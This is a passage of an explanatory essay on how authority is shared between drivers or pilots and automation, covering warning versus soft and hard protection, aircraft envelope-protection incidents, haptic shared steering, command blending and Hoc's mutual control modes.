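In the second case, the machine has to stop the driver from doing something, so its computer works in the opposite order. It first monitors the driver for signs of a lane change, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and checks the next lane only when it detects that a lane change is coming. A now means that the driver is about to change lanes, U that a faster vehicle is approaching in the next lane, and BO that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre.

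The probability of preventing a collision depends on how the machine intervenes:

| Intervention | Probability of preventing the collision |
|---|---|
| Warning | P("A"\|A) × P("U"\|U) × P(BO\|warning) |
| Soft protection | P("A"\|A) × P("U"\|U) × P(BO\|soft protection) |
| Hard protection | P("A"\|A) × P("U"\|U) |

Hard protection again works best because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. If the computer were never wrong, there would be no safety reason to choose anything else.

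When the lane is in fact free, the probability of a wrong intervention is P("A"|A) × P("U"|S) for warnings, soft protection and hard protection, but the consequences differ greatly. A wrong warning is annoying. Under soft protection, the driver can still change lanes by turning the wheel harder. Hard protection prevents the lane change, which could cause a crash if a lorry has stopped directly ahead.

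Inagaki and Sheridan don't expect the false-alarm rate to be easy to reduce. Engineers tend to prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, and drivers differ in skill and in how much risk they accept, so no single threshold will suit everyone.

They favour soft protection as a compromise, but its value depends on how often drivers give way when the machine is wrong, which their formulas leave out. Soft protection allows some collisions that hard protection would prevent, because some drivers push through into an occupied lane. To make up for that, drivers need to push through more often when the lane is free. A driver who has looked carefully and seen an empty lane may do so, but a driver who has missed a car in the blind spot also thinks the lane is empty and has just as much reason to push.

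Driver acceptance is the other argument for soft protection. In simulator experiments with a computer that made no mistakes, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it prohibit what they want to do. They suggest that letting the driver take back authority could also help when automatic braking is wrong.

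Either kind of protection has one advantage over a warning. It irritates the driver less when the computer wrongly infers that they are about to change lanes. A warning would sound for no reason, but a driver who isn't turning the wheel won't feel any resistance in it. This works only if the car gives no alert when the protection comes on, which fits badly with Billings's principle that people need to know what the automation is doing.

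### Do the errors occur independently?

Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the probabilities because they explicitly assume that the computer's check of the traffic and its check of the driver fail independently. A fault in a shared processor or power supply could make both checks fail at once.

Whether the errors are independent makes little difference in the braking example. If the computer detects 95% of dangers and 98% of inactive drivers, the probability that it gets both right is between 0.93 and 0.95, however the errors are related. The probability of braking wrongly can't exceed the false-alarm rate of 0.001, and it is already 0.00098 if the errors are independent.

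Assuming that errors are independent matters much more when a formula multiplies the probabilities of two small errors. Inagaki and Sheridan treat as negligible the chance that the computer both misreads a driver who has no intention of changing lanes and misjudges an empty lane. Suppose it makes the first error 5% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. If the errors are independent, they coincide once in 20,000 cases. If the second occurs only with the first, they coincide once in 1,000 cases, or 20 times as often.

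The driver and the computer may also tend to miss the same dangers, because low sun or heavy rain can make a hazard hard to see for both a person and a camera. The benefit of automatic braking depends on how often the computer recognises dangers that the driver has missed, and that rate may be well below the computer's average. If it recognised 80% of those dangers instead of 95%, automatic braking would prevent about 78% of the accidents rather than 93%.

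In aircraft, a lot can go wrong when supposedly separate errors have a common cause. The A321 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and its computers reject one if its reading differs too much from the average of the three. This works well if the sensors fail one at a time. On 5 November 2014, two of them stuck at about 4.5 degrees while an A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. This did no harm at first, but the alpha-prot threshold falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. According to the BFU, it had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet.

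The protection then activated and pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. It levelled off only after the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. Meanwhile, the computers rejected the one working sensor because it disagreed with the other two. The crew had to keep pulling on the stick for nearly an hour. Then, on advice from technicians on the ground, they switched off one of the air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. The manufacturer later warned airlines that in such a failure even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping.

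Six years earlier, two frozen sensors had caused the opposite error on an A320 near Perpignan, France. Water had entered the sensors when the aircraft was rinsed three days before the flight, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that the water froze at cruising altitude. The crew later slowed the aircraft to check that the stall protection worked. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors had disabled the protection, although the aircraft was still in normal law. The crew lost control, and the BEA reports that all seven people on board died.

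Neither accident tests the driving model's exact assumption, which concerns two different checks rather than duplicate sensors. But engineers often rely on duplicate sensors to make a false alarm very unlikely, and a shared cause of failure can make one much more likely than they calculated. If each sensor froze independently on one flight in 100,000, a given pair would freeze together on one flight in 10 billion. If the same water or cold always froze both, they would freeze together on one flight in 100,000. After the 2014 incident, regulators required new emergency procedures. A later US order, published by the Department of Transportation, required airlines to inspect certain sensors on the A320 family and replace some of them.

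Wrong interventions by envelope protection appear to be rare. In October 2008, one of the three air data units on a Qantas A330 began to send false readings, and a design flaw in the flight control computers' algorithm led them to pitch the aircraft down. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's accident investigators, reports that at least 110 passengers were injured. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) quotes the investigators' finding that this was the only known case in which the flaw had caused a pitch-down command in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

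At a rate that low, a protection that prevents enough stalls could be worth having even if one of its interventions injures a hundred people. However, the figure covers only one design flaw, and a different one came to light three years after the report came out, when the A321's sensors froze. There is also no comparable figure for how often protections prevent stalls, because those flights seldom lead to accident investigations.

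## The view that person and machine should act on the same controls together

David Abbink, Frank Flemisch, Brent Gillespie and other researchers think the driver and the machine should be steering together before a conflict begins. The driver would feel each small disagreement as a force on the steering wheel, and most disagreements would end before anyone had to decide who prevails. A driver's override and a hard limit on steering both settle a conflict after it has begun.

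Supporters of shared control usually compare it to two people moving furniture together. Each can feel through the furniture where the other is heading, and can either pull harder or go along.

### The case for steering together

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, set out four requirements for automation. The person should always remain in control, even if authority shifts smoothly back and forth, and should get continuous feedback about the automation and its limits. These two requirements echo Billings. The person should also interact with the automation continuously, and should perform better, or work less hard, than they would alone. Abbink and colleagues argue that forces on a common steering wheel, stick or pedal can meet all four requirements.

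Much of the argument is a criticism of traded control, in which the driver and the machine take turns steering. While the machine steers, the driver has little to do and may lose track of the situation, yet must take over at short notice when an alert sounds. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, point out that in aviation, people and automation are especially prone to errors during such transfers, because a transfer takes time and people can misunderstand who is responsible. In haptic shared control, the driver's hands stay on the wheel and there is no single moment of transfer. The driver can take more control by gripping harder and tensing the arm muscles, or give some up by relaxing.

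The driver can also notice a mistake sooner by feel than by sight. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, argue that the person and the machine should each perceive directly how the other is changing its action, without waiting for the vehicle to respond. Suppose a lane keeper starts to follow the wrong branch of a fork. A driver holding the wheel feels it start to turn before the car has drifted enough for someone only watching the road to see the mistake.

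The drawback of shared control is that the driver can't do anything else. The 2018 paper accepts that traded control may be better if the automation can recognise every situation that needs a person and announce it early enough, since the person can then safely attend to other things. According to the paper, shared control should help most where conditions change quickly and in ways the designers did not plan for.

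That expectation is largely untested. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues found ample evidence of short-term benefits, such as more accurate driving, but little evidence on whether people come to rely too much on the guidance or lose their skills. In 2018, Abbink and colleagues admitted that they and other researchers had mostly tested shared control in the conditions it was meant for, which hides its limitations. Bhardwaj's simulator experiment with 11 drivers is one of the few to compare shared control with traded control when something goes wrong.

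### Three torques on one steering wheel

A torque is a turning force, measured in newton metres (N·m). Three torques act on the steering wheel: the driver's, the motor's and the road's. The road's torque comes up through the steering linkage and tends to straighten the wheel. If θ is the wheel's angle and J is its inertia (its resistance to being turned faster or slower), then, leaving out friction,

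J × (angular acceleration of the wheel) = τ_driver + τ_machine + τ_road.

The simplest rule for the machine's torque imitates a spring. Griffiths and Gillespie described it in 2005 as giving the steering wheel a "home" position, which the automation moves as the road bends. The further the wheel is from this target angle, the harder the motor pulls it back:

τ_machine = K × (θ_machine − θ).

K is the stiffness of the spring. Researchers call it the *level of haptic authority*, because it determines how hard the machine pushes toward its own target angle.

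Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead and the driver wants to turn the wheel 20 degrees left. The machine's sensors have not detected the lorry, so its target angle is still zero. Suppose also that the road pulls the wheel back with 0.05 N·m per degree, and that this driver can exert at most 15 N·m. To hold the wheel at 20 degrees, the driver must match the machine's opposing torque and add 1 N·m to counter the road.

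| Stiffness (N·m per degree) | Cap on the machine's torque | Torque needed to hold 20 degrees | Can the driver do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 2 + 1 = 3 N·m | Yes, easily |
| 1 | None | 20 + 1 = 21 N·m | No, the wheel stops at about 14 degrees |
| 1 | 5 N·m | 5 + 1 = 6 N·m | Yes |

These figures are invented, except for the cap on guidance torque. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) caps that torque at 5 N·m, although the steering system can produce 70, so the driver can always overrule the guidance by turning harder. The cap makes this soft protection, whereas a stiff enough spring without a cap would amount to hard protection.

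Making the spring soft instead of capping it would give the driver little help. If a rut pushes the wheel with 2 N·m while the driver holds it loosely, the wheel turns about 13 degrees against the soft spring and only about 2 degrees against the stiff one. A stiff spring with a cap corrects small errors firmly and still lets a determined driver override it.

The cap also reduces how much the driver learns from the force. With a stiffness of 1 N·m per degree, the machine reaches its 5 N·m limit when the wheel is 5 degrees from the target. Beyond that, the driver feels the same force whether the wheel is 6 degrees from the target or 40.

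The rule can also account for how long a disagreement lasts. Bhardwaj and colleagues add a second term that grows while the gap remains and resets to zero once the wheel matches the target. With their settings, this term equals the spring's contribution after half a second of constant disagreement and keeps growing. A driver who holds a different course therefore feels an increasing push, even when the size of the disagreement stays the same.

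Designers have had little guidance on choosing the stiffness. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues found that none of the user studies with a fixed level of authority explained how the researchers had chosen the forces, and trial and error seemed to be the usual method. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues noted in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (2018) that guidelines existed by then for the guiding torques but not for the stiffness, which designers usually kept constant.

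### When driver and machine pull in opposite directions

A driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, which gets stiffer as the muscles tense. If the road's torque is small, the wheel settles where the two springs balance:

θ = (K_driver × θ_driver + K_machine × θ_machine) ÷ (K_driver + K_machine).

The resulting steering angle is an average of the driver's and the machine's target angles, weighted by the stiffness of each. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) therefore defines the level of authority as the relation between the driver's stiffness and the machine's.

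An average can be worse than either of the plans it combines. Suppose the driver wants to avoid an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left, and the machine by steering 20 degrees right. If they are equally stiff, the wheel stays at zero and the car drives straight into the obstacle. In a computer simulation of a steering wheel, Izadi and colleagues gave the driver and the machine opposite goals and kept the machine's stiffness fixed. The two cancelled out, and the wheel hardly moved.

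The proposed remedy is software that keeps recalculating the machine's stiffness, looking two seconds ahead. It is designed to keep the combined torque close to the minimum needed for a safe manoeuvre and to minimise the difference between the driver's torque and the machine's. When the simulated driver and machine had opposite goals, the machine's stiffness fell and the wheel could move again.

But this calculation requires the minimum safe torque in advance, as well as the driver's intention and arm stiffness. Izadi and colleagues assumed all three. They plan to estimate stiffness with a grip sensor, but that would not show which way around the obstacle is safe. In their simulations, a higher minimum safe torque also increased the conflict between driver and automation over the steering wheel.

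It may work better for the driver and the machine to agree on the manoeuvre itself. Flemisch and colleagues argue that sharing control of the wheel is truly effective only if person and machine also cooperate on tactics and strategy. Bhardwaj's system does this in a small way. It plans a new path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the current angle of the steering wheel, so a driver who has begun to steer left is more likely to get a path that goes left.

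### Blending the two commands

A designer can also combine the commands in software. A steer-by-wire car works like a fly-by-wire aircraft, with a computer between the steering wheel and the front wheels, and the computer can mix the driver's command with the machine's on the way:

u = (1 − α)u_human + αu_machine.

Here u is the command the car carries out, and α is the machine's share, from 0 to 1. If the driver turns the wheel one degree further, u changes by only 1 − α degrees.

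In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, the driver's input is 20 degrees and the machine's is zero. The last column shows how far the driver would have to turn the wheel to get 20 degrees despite the machine's input.

| α | Command the car carries out | Turn needed to get 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 degrees | 20 degrees |
| 0.5 | 10 degrees | 40 degrees |
| 0.9 | 2 degrees | 200 degrees |
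| 0.99 | 0.2 degrees | 2,000 degrees |
| 1 | 0 degrees | No turn is enough |

At 0.99 the driver still has some influence in theory, but would have to turn the wheel more than five full times to use it, and at 1 the steering wheel has no effect.

In haptic shared control, by contrast, the position of the wheel still directly commands the car's steering. If the driver turns the wheel 20 degrees, the car responds to the full 20 degrees. A very stiff motor may prevent the driver from turning it that far, but the driver can feel the motor resisting. In a blended system, the wheel may turn freely while the car barely responds. Abbink and colleagues (2018) object that blending gives the machine final authority over the steering and hides what the machine is doing unless the designer adds feedback. A changing α also changes how far the car turns for a given movement of the wheel, so drivers may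 need a long time to adapt. Abbink and colleagues accept that blending may work well where the automation is always reliable and the driver is unlikely to steer responsibly.

Some systems add the human and machine commands instead of averaging them. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, do this for a car's speed during a lane change, using u = u_human + u_machine. They argue that the driver keeps authority because the driver's command always enters the formula in full. But the machine could still cancel that command by adding its exact opposite, so the driver's authority has to be protected by limiting the machine's contribution. Wu and colleagues propose a controller designed to keep its own effort low. In simulations based on recorded traffic, it intervened less than their standard controller but was somewhat worse at smoothing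 out speed changes.

Blended control can still let the driver feel what the machine is doing. *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving* (Shoji, Nakade and colleagues, 2023) describes a test vehicle on which the Japanese steering supplier JTEKT combined both methods. The software adds the driver's steering to the automated steering, and a simulated spring gives the driver a small torque towards the automated path. Conventional lane centring switches off when the driver pushes hard enough, but this system stays on. In the test, the driver steered away from roadworks for about six seconds, and the car then went back to following the automated path.

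The car automatically returns to the automated path whenever the driver lets go of the wheel. This is useful if that path is safe, but if the driver is avoiding something the sensors have missed and lets go too early, the car would steer back towards it. Shoji and colleagues leave the job of making the return safe to the parts of the system that plan manoeuvres and routes.

### Rules for changing authority

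A fixed stiffness or a fixed α will sometimes be wrong, since a drowsy driver needs more help than an alert one. Many researchers therefore vary authority according to the driver, the traffic, or how well the driver and the automation agree.

The most direct rules let the driver set the machine's authority physically. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues tested eight people on a system whose guidance strength depended on how hard they gripped the control. They suggest this system could serve as an intuitive manual override if the guidance malfunctioned. In *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the machine gives way when the driver's arm is stiff enough to steer accurately without help. A more elaborate rule, in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015), depends on whether the driver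 or the machine has the initiative and whether their goals match.

Wu and colleagues cite lane-change systems that shift authority according to a calculated risk, and path-following systems that shift it according to the driver's workload or the size of the steering error. A simple risk-based rule might set α at zero when a collision is at least four seconds away and raise it steadily to 0.8 at one second. At 2.5 seconds, α would be 0.4 and the driver's steering would count for 60%. JTEKT's design includes a selector that normally shifts authority gradually between manual, shared and automated steering, but could switch to automated steering at once in an emergency.

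The two kinds of rule can contradict each other just when the choice matters most. As the car approaches the stopped lorry, the calculated risk rises and the driver's grip tightens. A rule based on risk gives the machine more authority, while one based on arm stiffness gives it less. A tight grip doesn't prove that the driver is right, since a panicking driver grips hard too. But if the sensors report an obstacle that isn't there, the risk-based rule could cut the driver's influence to a fifth. So the designer still has to decide who should prevail, though the decision is less visible because it is inside the rule for changing α.

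Varying authority also makes the machine less predictable. According to the 2011 paper by Abbink and colleagues, people may find it harder to know what automation is doing and to spot its failures when it changes its own level of authority. Researchers have hoped to avoid many of these problems by letting the person change the level, as Smisek's grip control does.

### When bad assistance moves the safety limit

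A rule that adjusts authority relies on measurements that the machine's own actions can affect. Suppose a lane keeper mistakes a line of tar for the lane marking and steers towards a crash barrier. The calculated risk rises, so a risk-based rule gives the lane keeper more authority, even though its steering is causing the danger.

*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, September 2026) described a related problem, in which bad assistance moves the limit that should restrain it. As a simplified example, suppose a rule allows assistance to move an aircraft's nose by at most 1 degree from a reference angle, but resets that reference to the current angle every second. Faulty assistance could then move the nose 10 degrees in 10 seconds without breaking the rule.

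In the system that Uzun and Yildiz studied, the limits apply to the pilot's workload, which they define as the square of the pilot's control input plus the square of its rate of change. Software adjusts the assistance to keep this workload within a band. The band has a lower limit because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation. In their earlier method, from 2025, the band moved with the aircraft's actual flight so that it could adapt to different phases of the task. But when the assistance was faulty, the band followed the disturbed flight and kept letting the faulty commands through.

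Their remedy is to calculate the band from a simulated flight that the assistance can't affect. When the assistance comes on, a computer starts simulating the same pilot flying the same aircraft without help, and the band follows the workload in that simulation.

A second limit keeps the real aircraft close to the modelled one. If e is the difference between their states, the software requires

η² − eᵀWe ≥ 0.

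The term eᵀWe weights all the differences, in speed, angle and so on, by their effect on the pilot's control inputs over time, and combines them into one number. The designer chooses η, which sets how large that number may get.

An expression like the one on the left, called a *barrier function*, measures how much margin remains before the limit. The software lets the margin shrink no faster than a rate proportional to what is left, so the margin can approach zero but not fall below it. At every moment, the software selects the permitted assistance closest to what the assistance system requested. Uzun and Yildiz make the workload band just wide enough that zero assistance is always permitted, so the software always has a solution, even if it is to let the pilot fly alone.

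They tested the method in a computer simulation in which a pilot model had to make an F-16 follow a changing pitch angle. The assistance began after 10 seconds. It worked properly in one run and had a severe fault in four others. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot model flying alone, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Assistance | Without the safety software | With it |
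|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily further off | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed, so that it opposes the pilot | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The software removed most or all of the harm in every faulty case. Uzun and Yildiz also tested their earlier method on the drifting fault, and its band shifted with the disturbed flight, while the new method's band stayed in place. But the software also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that was working properly, because it limits any large departure from what the pilot would do alone, including helpful ones.

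No human pilot took part, and the simulated pilot behaved exactly like the model from which the software calculated its limits. A real pilot would differ from this model, so the limits would be too tight at some moments and too loose at others. The software also needs the pitch angle the pilot is trying to follow. The simulation supplied that angle, but a real system would often have to estimate it.

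The method also assumes a well-trained pilot who can keep the aircraft stable without help, so flying alone is a sensible fallback when the assistance is faulty. If the pilot makes a mistake, however, the same limits keep the machine close to that mistaken course.

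## The view that one party should act while the other checks

In mutual control, as the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc describes it, one party acts while the other works through the same task in the background and intervenes if the two results differ. This allows the checking party to judge the other's actions independently, which neither a driver nor a machine can do when they steer together.

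Airline pilots already work this way, with one flying and the other monitoring. Research on flight crews led specialists to recommend mutual control because nobody can anticipate every error that people, complicated machines and changing conditions might produce together. A second party can notice that a car is heading for the verge even when the cause is an error that its designers did not foresee and so could not rule out.

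### Useful and harmful interference

Hoc and colleagues base their two-agent model on Hoc's earlier definition of cooperation. In that definition, two agents cooperate if their activities can interfere with each other and each tries to manage the interference to make the other's work or their common task easier.

Hoc uses "interference" neutrally and distinguishes four kinds. One agent may have to do something before the other can begin, as when a driver brings the car into a marked lane so that lane centring can start. The agents may disturb each other's activities, as when both apply force to the steering wheel. One may check the other, which is mutual control. Finally, both may be able to do the job, and whichever is better placed at the time does it, as when either the driver or the emergency braking stops the car.

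Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead, can hinder a driver even when it works as intended. It slows the car as it closes in on a lorry, even if the driver is about to overtake, because it cannot detect the driver's intention. Nilsson, in a simulator in 1995, and Saad and Villame, on real roads in 1999, found that drivers using it spent more time in the overtaking lane, probably because they pulled out early to avoid being slowed down.

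Hoc's definition requires both agents to manage the interference, but a machine has little ability to recognise a driver's goals, so the driver does most of the work. This work takes place on three levels. *Cooperation in action* means dealing with interference as it happens. *Cooperation in planning* means maintaining a shared picture of the road, the goal and who is doing what. *Meta-cooperation* concerns each agent's model of itself and the other.

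A lane departure warning involves all three kinds of cooperation. It shakes the wheel when the car drifts (action), but not when the indicator is on, because the driver presumably means to cross the line (planning). It works only if its designer knows which signals drivers respond to and the driver knows what it cannot detect (meta-cooperation).

People can lose the benefit of an automatic system if they misunderstand how it works. In 2002, Broughton and Baughan found that anti-lock brakes reduced accidents among younger drivers but not among older ones. One explanation is that older drivers kept pumping the brake pedal, as they had learned to do in cars without the system, instead of pressing it firmly and letting the computer pump the brakes.

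### Four modes, and the forms of mutual control

Hoc, Young and Blosseville sort driving aids into four modes: perception, mutual control, function delegation and full automation. They divide mutual control into warning, action suggestion, limit and correction.

| Mode | What the machine does | Example in lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Adds to what the driver can see or feel | A display highlights the edges of the lane at night |
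| Mutual control: warning | Criticises what the driver is doing | A sound comes from the side towards which the car is drifting |
| Mutual control: action suggestion | Prompts a particular movement | The steering wheel pulses towards the lane centre |
| Mutual control: limit | Makes a risky movement harder | The wheel resists a turn out of the lane |
| Mutual control: correction | Briefly takes over to restore a safe path | The car steers itself back from the edge |
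| Function delegation | Performs a function the driver has handed over | Lane centring |
| Full automation | Controls both steering and speed | The car drives itself through a tunnel |

A warning requires more interpretation from the driver than an action suggestion does. After a chime, the driver has to work out what is wrong and choose a response. A steering-wheel pulse towards the lane centre starts the right movement in the driver's hands but does not bring the car back by itself. Navarro, Mars and Hoc reported in 2007 that such pulses worked better than other lane departure warnings. In the test-track experiments by Hoc and colleagues, however, the effects of the pulses varied more between drivers than the effects of a warning did.

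The usual example of a limit is an accelerator pedal that stiffens near the speed limit, a form of soft protection. Várhelyi and colleagues found in 2004 that such a pedal reduced drivers' speeds.

Systems that correct the driver existed only as prototypes when Hoc and colleagues developed their scheme, but drivers can now buy them. According to its manual entry, Honda's *Road Departure Mitigation System* works between about 45 and 90 mph, and the driver can choose a "Warning only" setting, in which it does not operate the steering wheel. The system also keeps its last on-or-off setting when the car restarts, so someone who borrows the car may be wrong about whether it is checking their steering.

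"Full automation" in this scheme can be a temporary state in a car that a person otherwise drives, and it may last only a few seconds. Hoc and colleagues have two situations in mind. In one, the driver is unable to act, as when a car brakes in an emergency for someone who has not reacted. In the other, the risk is unusually high, as in a tunnel.

A car can use several modes at once because they work on different timescales. Perception aids and delegated functions run continuously. Warnings and suggestions come before the danger, while limits and corrections come just before or just after the situation becomes critical. For example, a driver may delegate speed to adaptive cruise control and steer by hand while a lane departure warning system monitors the steering.

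### Where a limit becomes shared steering

In *Lateral control assistance and driver behavior in emergency situations*, Mas, Merienne and Kemeny (2011) tested two lane-keeping devices on a Renault simulator. The lane departure warning, which they class as action suggestion, shook the steering wheel once the car had strayed more than 85 centimetres, pushing four times as hard towards the lane centre as away from it. The lane keeping assistant, which they class as a limit, pushed the wheel back towards the centre, most strongly at the edge of the lane, but not hard enough to steer the car on its own.

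That label is questionable. A stiff accelerator pedal has no effect on a driver whose foot is off it, because a limit only opposes what the driver does. The lane keeping assistant pushes a drifting car back even when the driver does nothing, so it does some of the steering. It behaves much like the spring in haptic shared control.

Flemisch (2008) describes a lane-keeping system that supplies about 80% of the force needed to keep the car on the road and leaves the other 20% to the driver, so that the driver stays involved. Because the system does most of the steering, it would be odd to call it a check on the driver's steering.

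*A Review of Shared Control in Automated Vehicles* (Sarabia) excludes warnings and decision aids from shared control because they are meant for situations in which only the driver is driving. By this test, a device that shakes the wheel without changing the car's path belongs to mutual control. A limit that only resists the driver also belongs there, but once it starts pushing the wheel by itself, the driver and the machine are sharing the steering. *Lateral control assistance in car driving* (Navarro, Mars and Young, 2011) similarly sorts lane-control devices into four levels according to what the driver does.

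The boundary matters because a machine that helps steer is no longer an independent check on the steering. If the car stays in its lane, the machine can't easily detect whether the driver is steering well or has stopped steering and left it to the motor.

The experiment gave little reason to prefer either device. It divided 27 Renault employees into three groups, one for each device and one with neither. Both devices improved lane keeping in a long bend but made no clear difference on a straight road. Near the end of the drive, every driver avoided a parked truck that came into view late, at the end of a bend. One driver with the lane keeping assistant then lost control and left the road, but a single case in such a small group could easily be chance.

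### Delegating a function

In function delegation, the machine acts and the person checks its work. This differs from dividing a task into separate parts, where neither party has to follow what the other does. With anti-lock braking, for example, the driver doesn't check how the computer regulates the brake pressure.

Hoc and colleagues nevertheless count anti-lock braking as function delegation. They call this form *mediated*, because the machine comes between the driver's action and its effect. Early versions had a button to switch the system off, so drivers could decide whether to use it. As manufacturers removed the button, anti-lock braking became a fixed property of the car. Young, Stanton and Harris class such systems as automation of the vehicle rather than of driving, which seems the better description.

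The other form, which Hoc and colleagues call *regulated*, is closer to what people usually mean by delegation. For example, a driver chooses to switch on adaptive cruise control, sets a speed and a gap, and can switch it off at any time. The system controls the speed, but the driver still has to make sure that the speed is right.

In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people should be able to delegate to automation as a supervisor delegates to a capable subordinate. A supervisor states a goal, rules out some ways of reaching it, and sometimes prescribes part of the plan, but rarely dictates every movement. How much they specify depends on the time available and on how well they know the subordinate.

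This requires a shared model of the task, so that "overtake" refers to the same sequence of steps for both the person and the automation. Miller and Parasuraman described a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed aircraft called Playbook, named after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. The operator calls a "play" and can then adjust its details, instead of programming the whole mission or accepting whatever the computer proposes.

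In a car, the driver might set the goal of passing a lorry before the next exit, with the constraints that the car stay below 110 km/h and not move into a gap of less than two seconds. The machine would choose when to pass. The constraints would also make the machine easier to check, because a driver who saw the car moving into a one-second gap would know that something was wrong without having to work out the machine's plan.

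Most drivers can't yet delegate in this much detail. Adaptive cruise control lets them set a speed and a gap, and lane centring usually lets them do little more than turn it on or off. The comparison with a subordinate is also limited. A sensible employee respects unstated constraints, such as not forcing a motorcyclist to brake, but a machine follows them only if its designer has thought of them. This brings back the problem that mutual control was supposed to solve, so the person still has to watch for mistakes that the instructions did not cover.

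### One lane change through three layers

Inagaki combines three layers of help in one scheme. The machine first supports the driver's perception. It then compares the driver's behaviour with the traffic and alerts the driver if the two don't match. It acts if the mismatch continues or too little time is left.

In the earlier example, a driver is about to change lanes with a car in the blind spot. A light in the mirror warns of the car, but the driver misses the light, indicates and begins to turn. An alert then sounds, and if the driver keeps turning, the steering wheel stiffens.

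| Layer | Error it can catch | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror light | The driver has not noticed the other car | The driver doesn't look at the mirror, or sees the light and misjudges the gap |
| Alert | The driver has started to turn without knowing about the car, but still has time to stop | The driver responds too late, or dismisses the alert for a plausible but wrong reason |
| Stiffer steering | The driver has not responded to the alert, or has no time to | The driver is determined and pushes through |

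An alert is useful only if the driver has time to respond to it. Suppose the side of the car is 85 centimetres from the lane line and moving towards it at 0.7 metres per second. It will reach the line in about 1.2 seconds, so a driver who needs one second to respond can just avoid crossing it. At 1 metre per second, the car reaches the line in 0.85 seconds, before the driver has responded, so the machine would have to skip the alert and stiffen the wheel at once.

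The layers also have to interpret the driver's signals correctly. Both devices that Mas and colleagues tested switched off when the driver indicated, so that they would not interfere with a deliberate lane change. In this example, the lane keeper would not stop the driver from steering into the hidden car. A blind-spot system has to treat the indicator as a reason to check the next lane instead. If a car had only the lane keeper, a driver who indicated would get less protection than one who forgot to.

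Three layers make an accident very unlikely only when the error is the driver's. In an invented example, 1,000 drivers are about to move towards a hidden car. The mirror light stops 60% of them, the alert stops 70% of those who remain, and the stiffer wheel stops 80% of the rest, leaving 24 who continue into the occupied lane.

If all three layers depend on the same rear sensor, and it misses 5% of cars, 50 of the 1,000 drivers get no light, alert or resistance. Of the other 950, about 23 continue despite all three, so the total who continue rises from 24 to about 73. Replacing the stiffer wheel with hard protection would stop the 23 but none of the 50. A second sensor of a different type or a look over the shoulder might help those 50.

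The mirror light could make drivers less likely to look. If it has come on reliably for months, a driver may start to treat an unlit mirror as proof that the lane is clear. Inagaki distinguishes *overtrust*, wrongly judging a system to be trustworthy, from *overreliance*, acting on that judgement. Here, overtrust would be believing that the light always comes on when a car is there, and overreliance would be changing lanes without looking. That would remove the only check in this example that does not depend on the sensor.

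A false detection also passes through all three layers. If the sensor reports a car in an empty lane, the light comes on, the alert sounds and the wheel stiffens. Again, only the driver can catch the error, which is one reason to let the driver override the resistance.

### When the driver and lane centring check each other

When lane centring is on, the driver and the machine check each other. The machine steers while the driver watches the road and checks the steering, and the machine monitors whether the driver is still watching.

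The driver can catch the machine following the wrong line or drifting towards a barrier. The driver also has to handle situations that basic lane centring is not designed for, such as an obstacle in the lane. But the driver judges the machine mainly by the car's path, which can look normal for some time after the camera has stopped detecting a lane marking. A display of the markings the machine is tracking, which Hoc's terms would class as a perception aid, could help the driver notice the problem earlier.

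The machine has to rely on indirect signs too, such as the position of the driver's hands and eyes. It can detect a driver who has let go of the wheel or is looking at a phone, but not one who holds the wheel and faces the road while thinking about something else. Fuchs similarly argues that, in partly automated driving, the signs a car can monitor do not guarantee that the driver is looking out for hazards and ready to respond. Fuchs also objects that the effort to automate cars has given the driver a marginal role, and that driver monitoring is a reaction to the resulting loss of attention.

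A lane change complicates the arrangement. In a car that can't change lanes by itself, the driver takes over the steering and the blind-spot system checks the driver. Once the car is in the new lane, lane centring resumes and the driver goes back to checking it. The roles switch twice within a few seconds, and if the driver wrongly assumes that lane centring has resumed, nobody may be steering.

Inagaki's layers could also deal with a driver who stops supervising. The car could show that lane centring is on and needs watching, then sound an alert if the driver looks away for too long. It is much less clear what the car should do if the driver doesn't respond. It could correct the driver's error during the dangerous lane change by resisting the turn, but it cannot replace the driver's supervision with its own, because the driver was there to catch mistakes that the car doesn't recognise.

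Switching off lane centring would hand the steering to a driver who has just failed to respond. The machine could instead keep steering and stop the car, which is probably better if the driver has fainted. But stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, and until it stops, the car depends on the same lane detection that the driver should have been checking.

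## Can a person stop a machine that is wrong?

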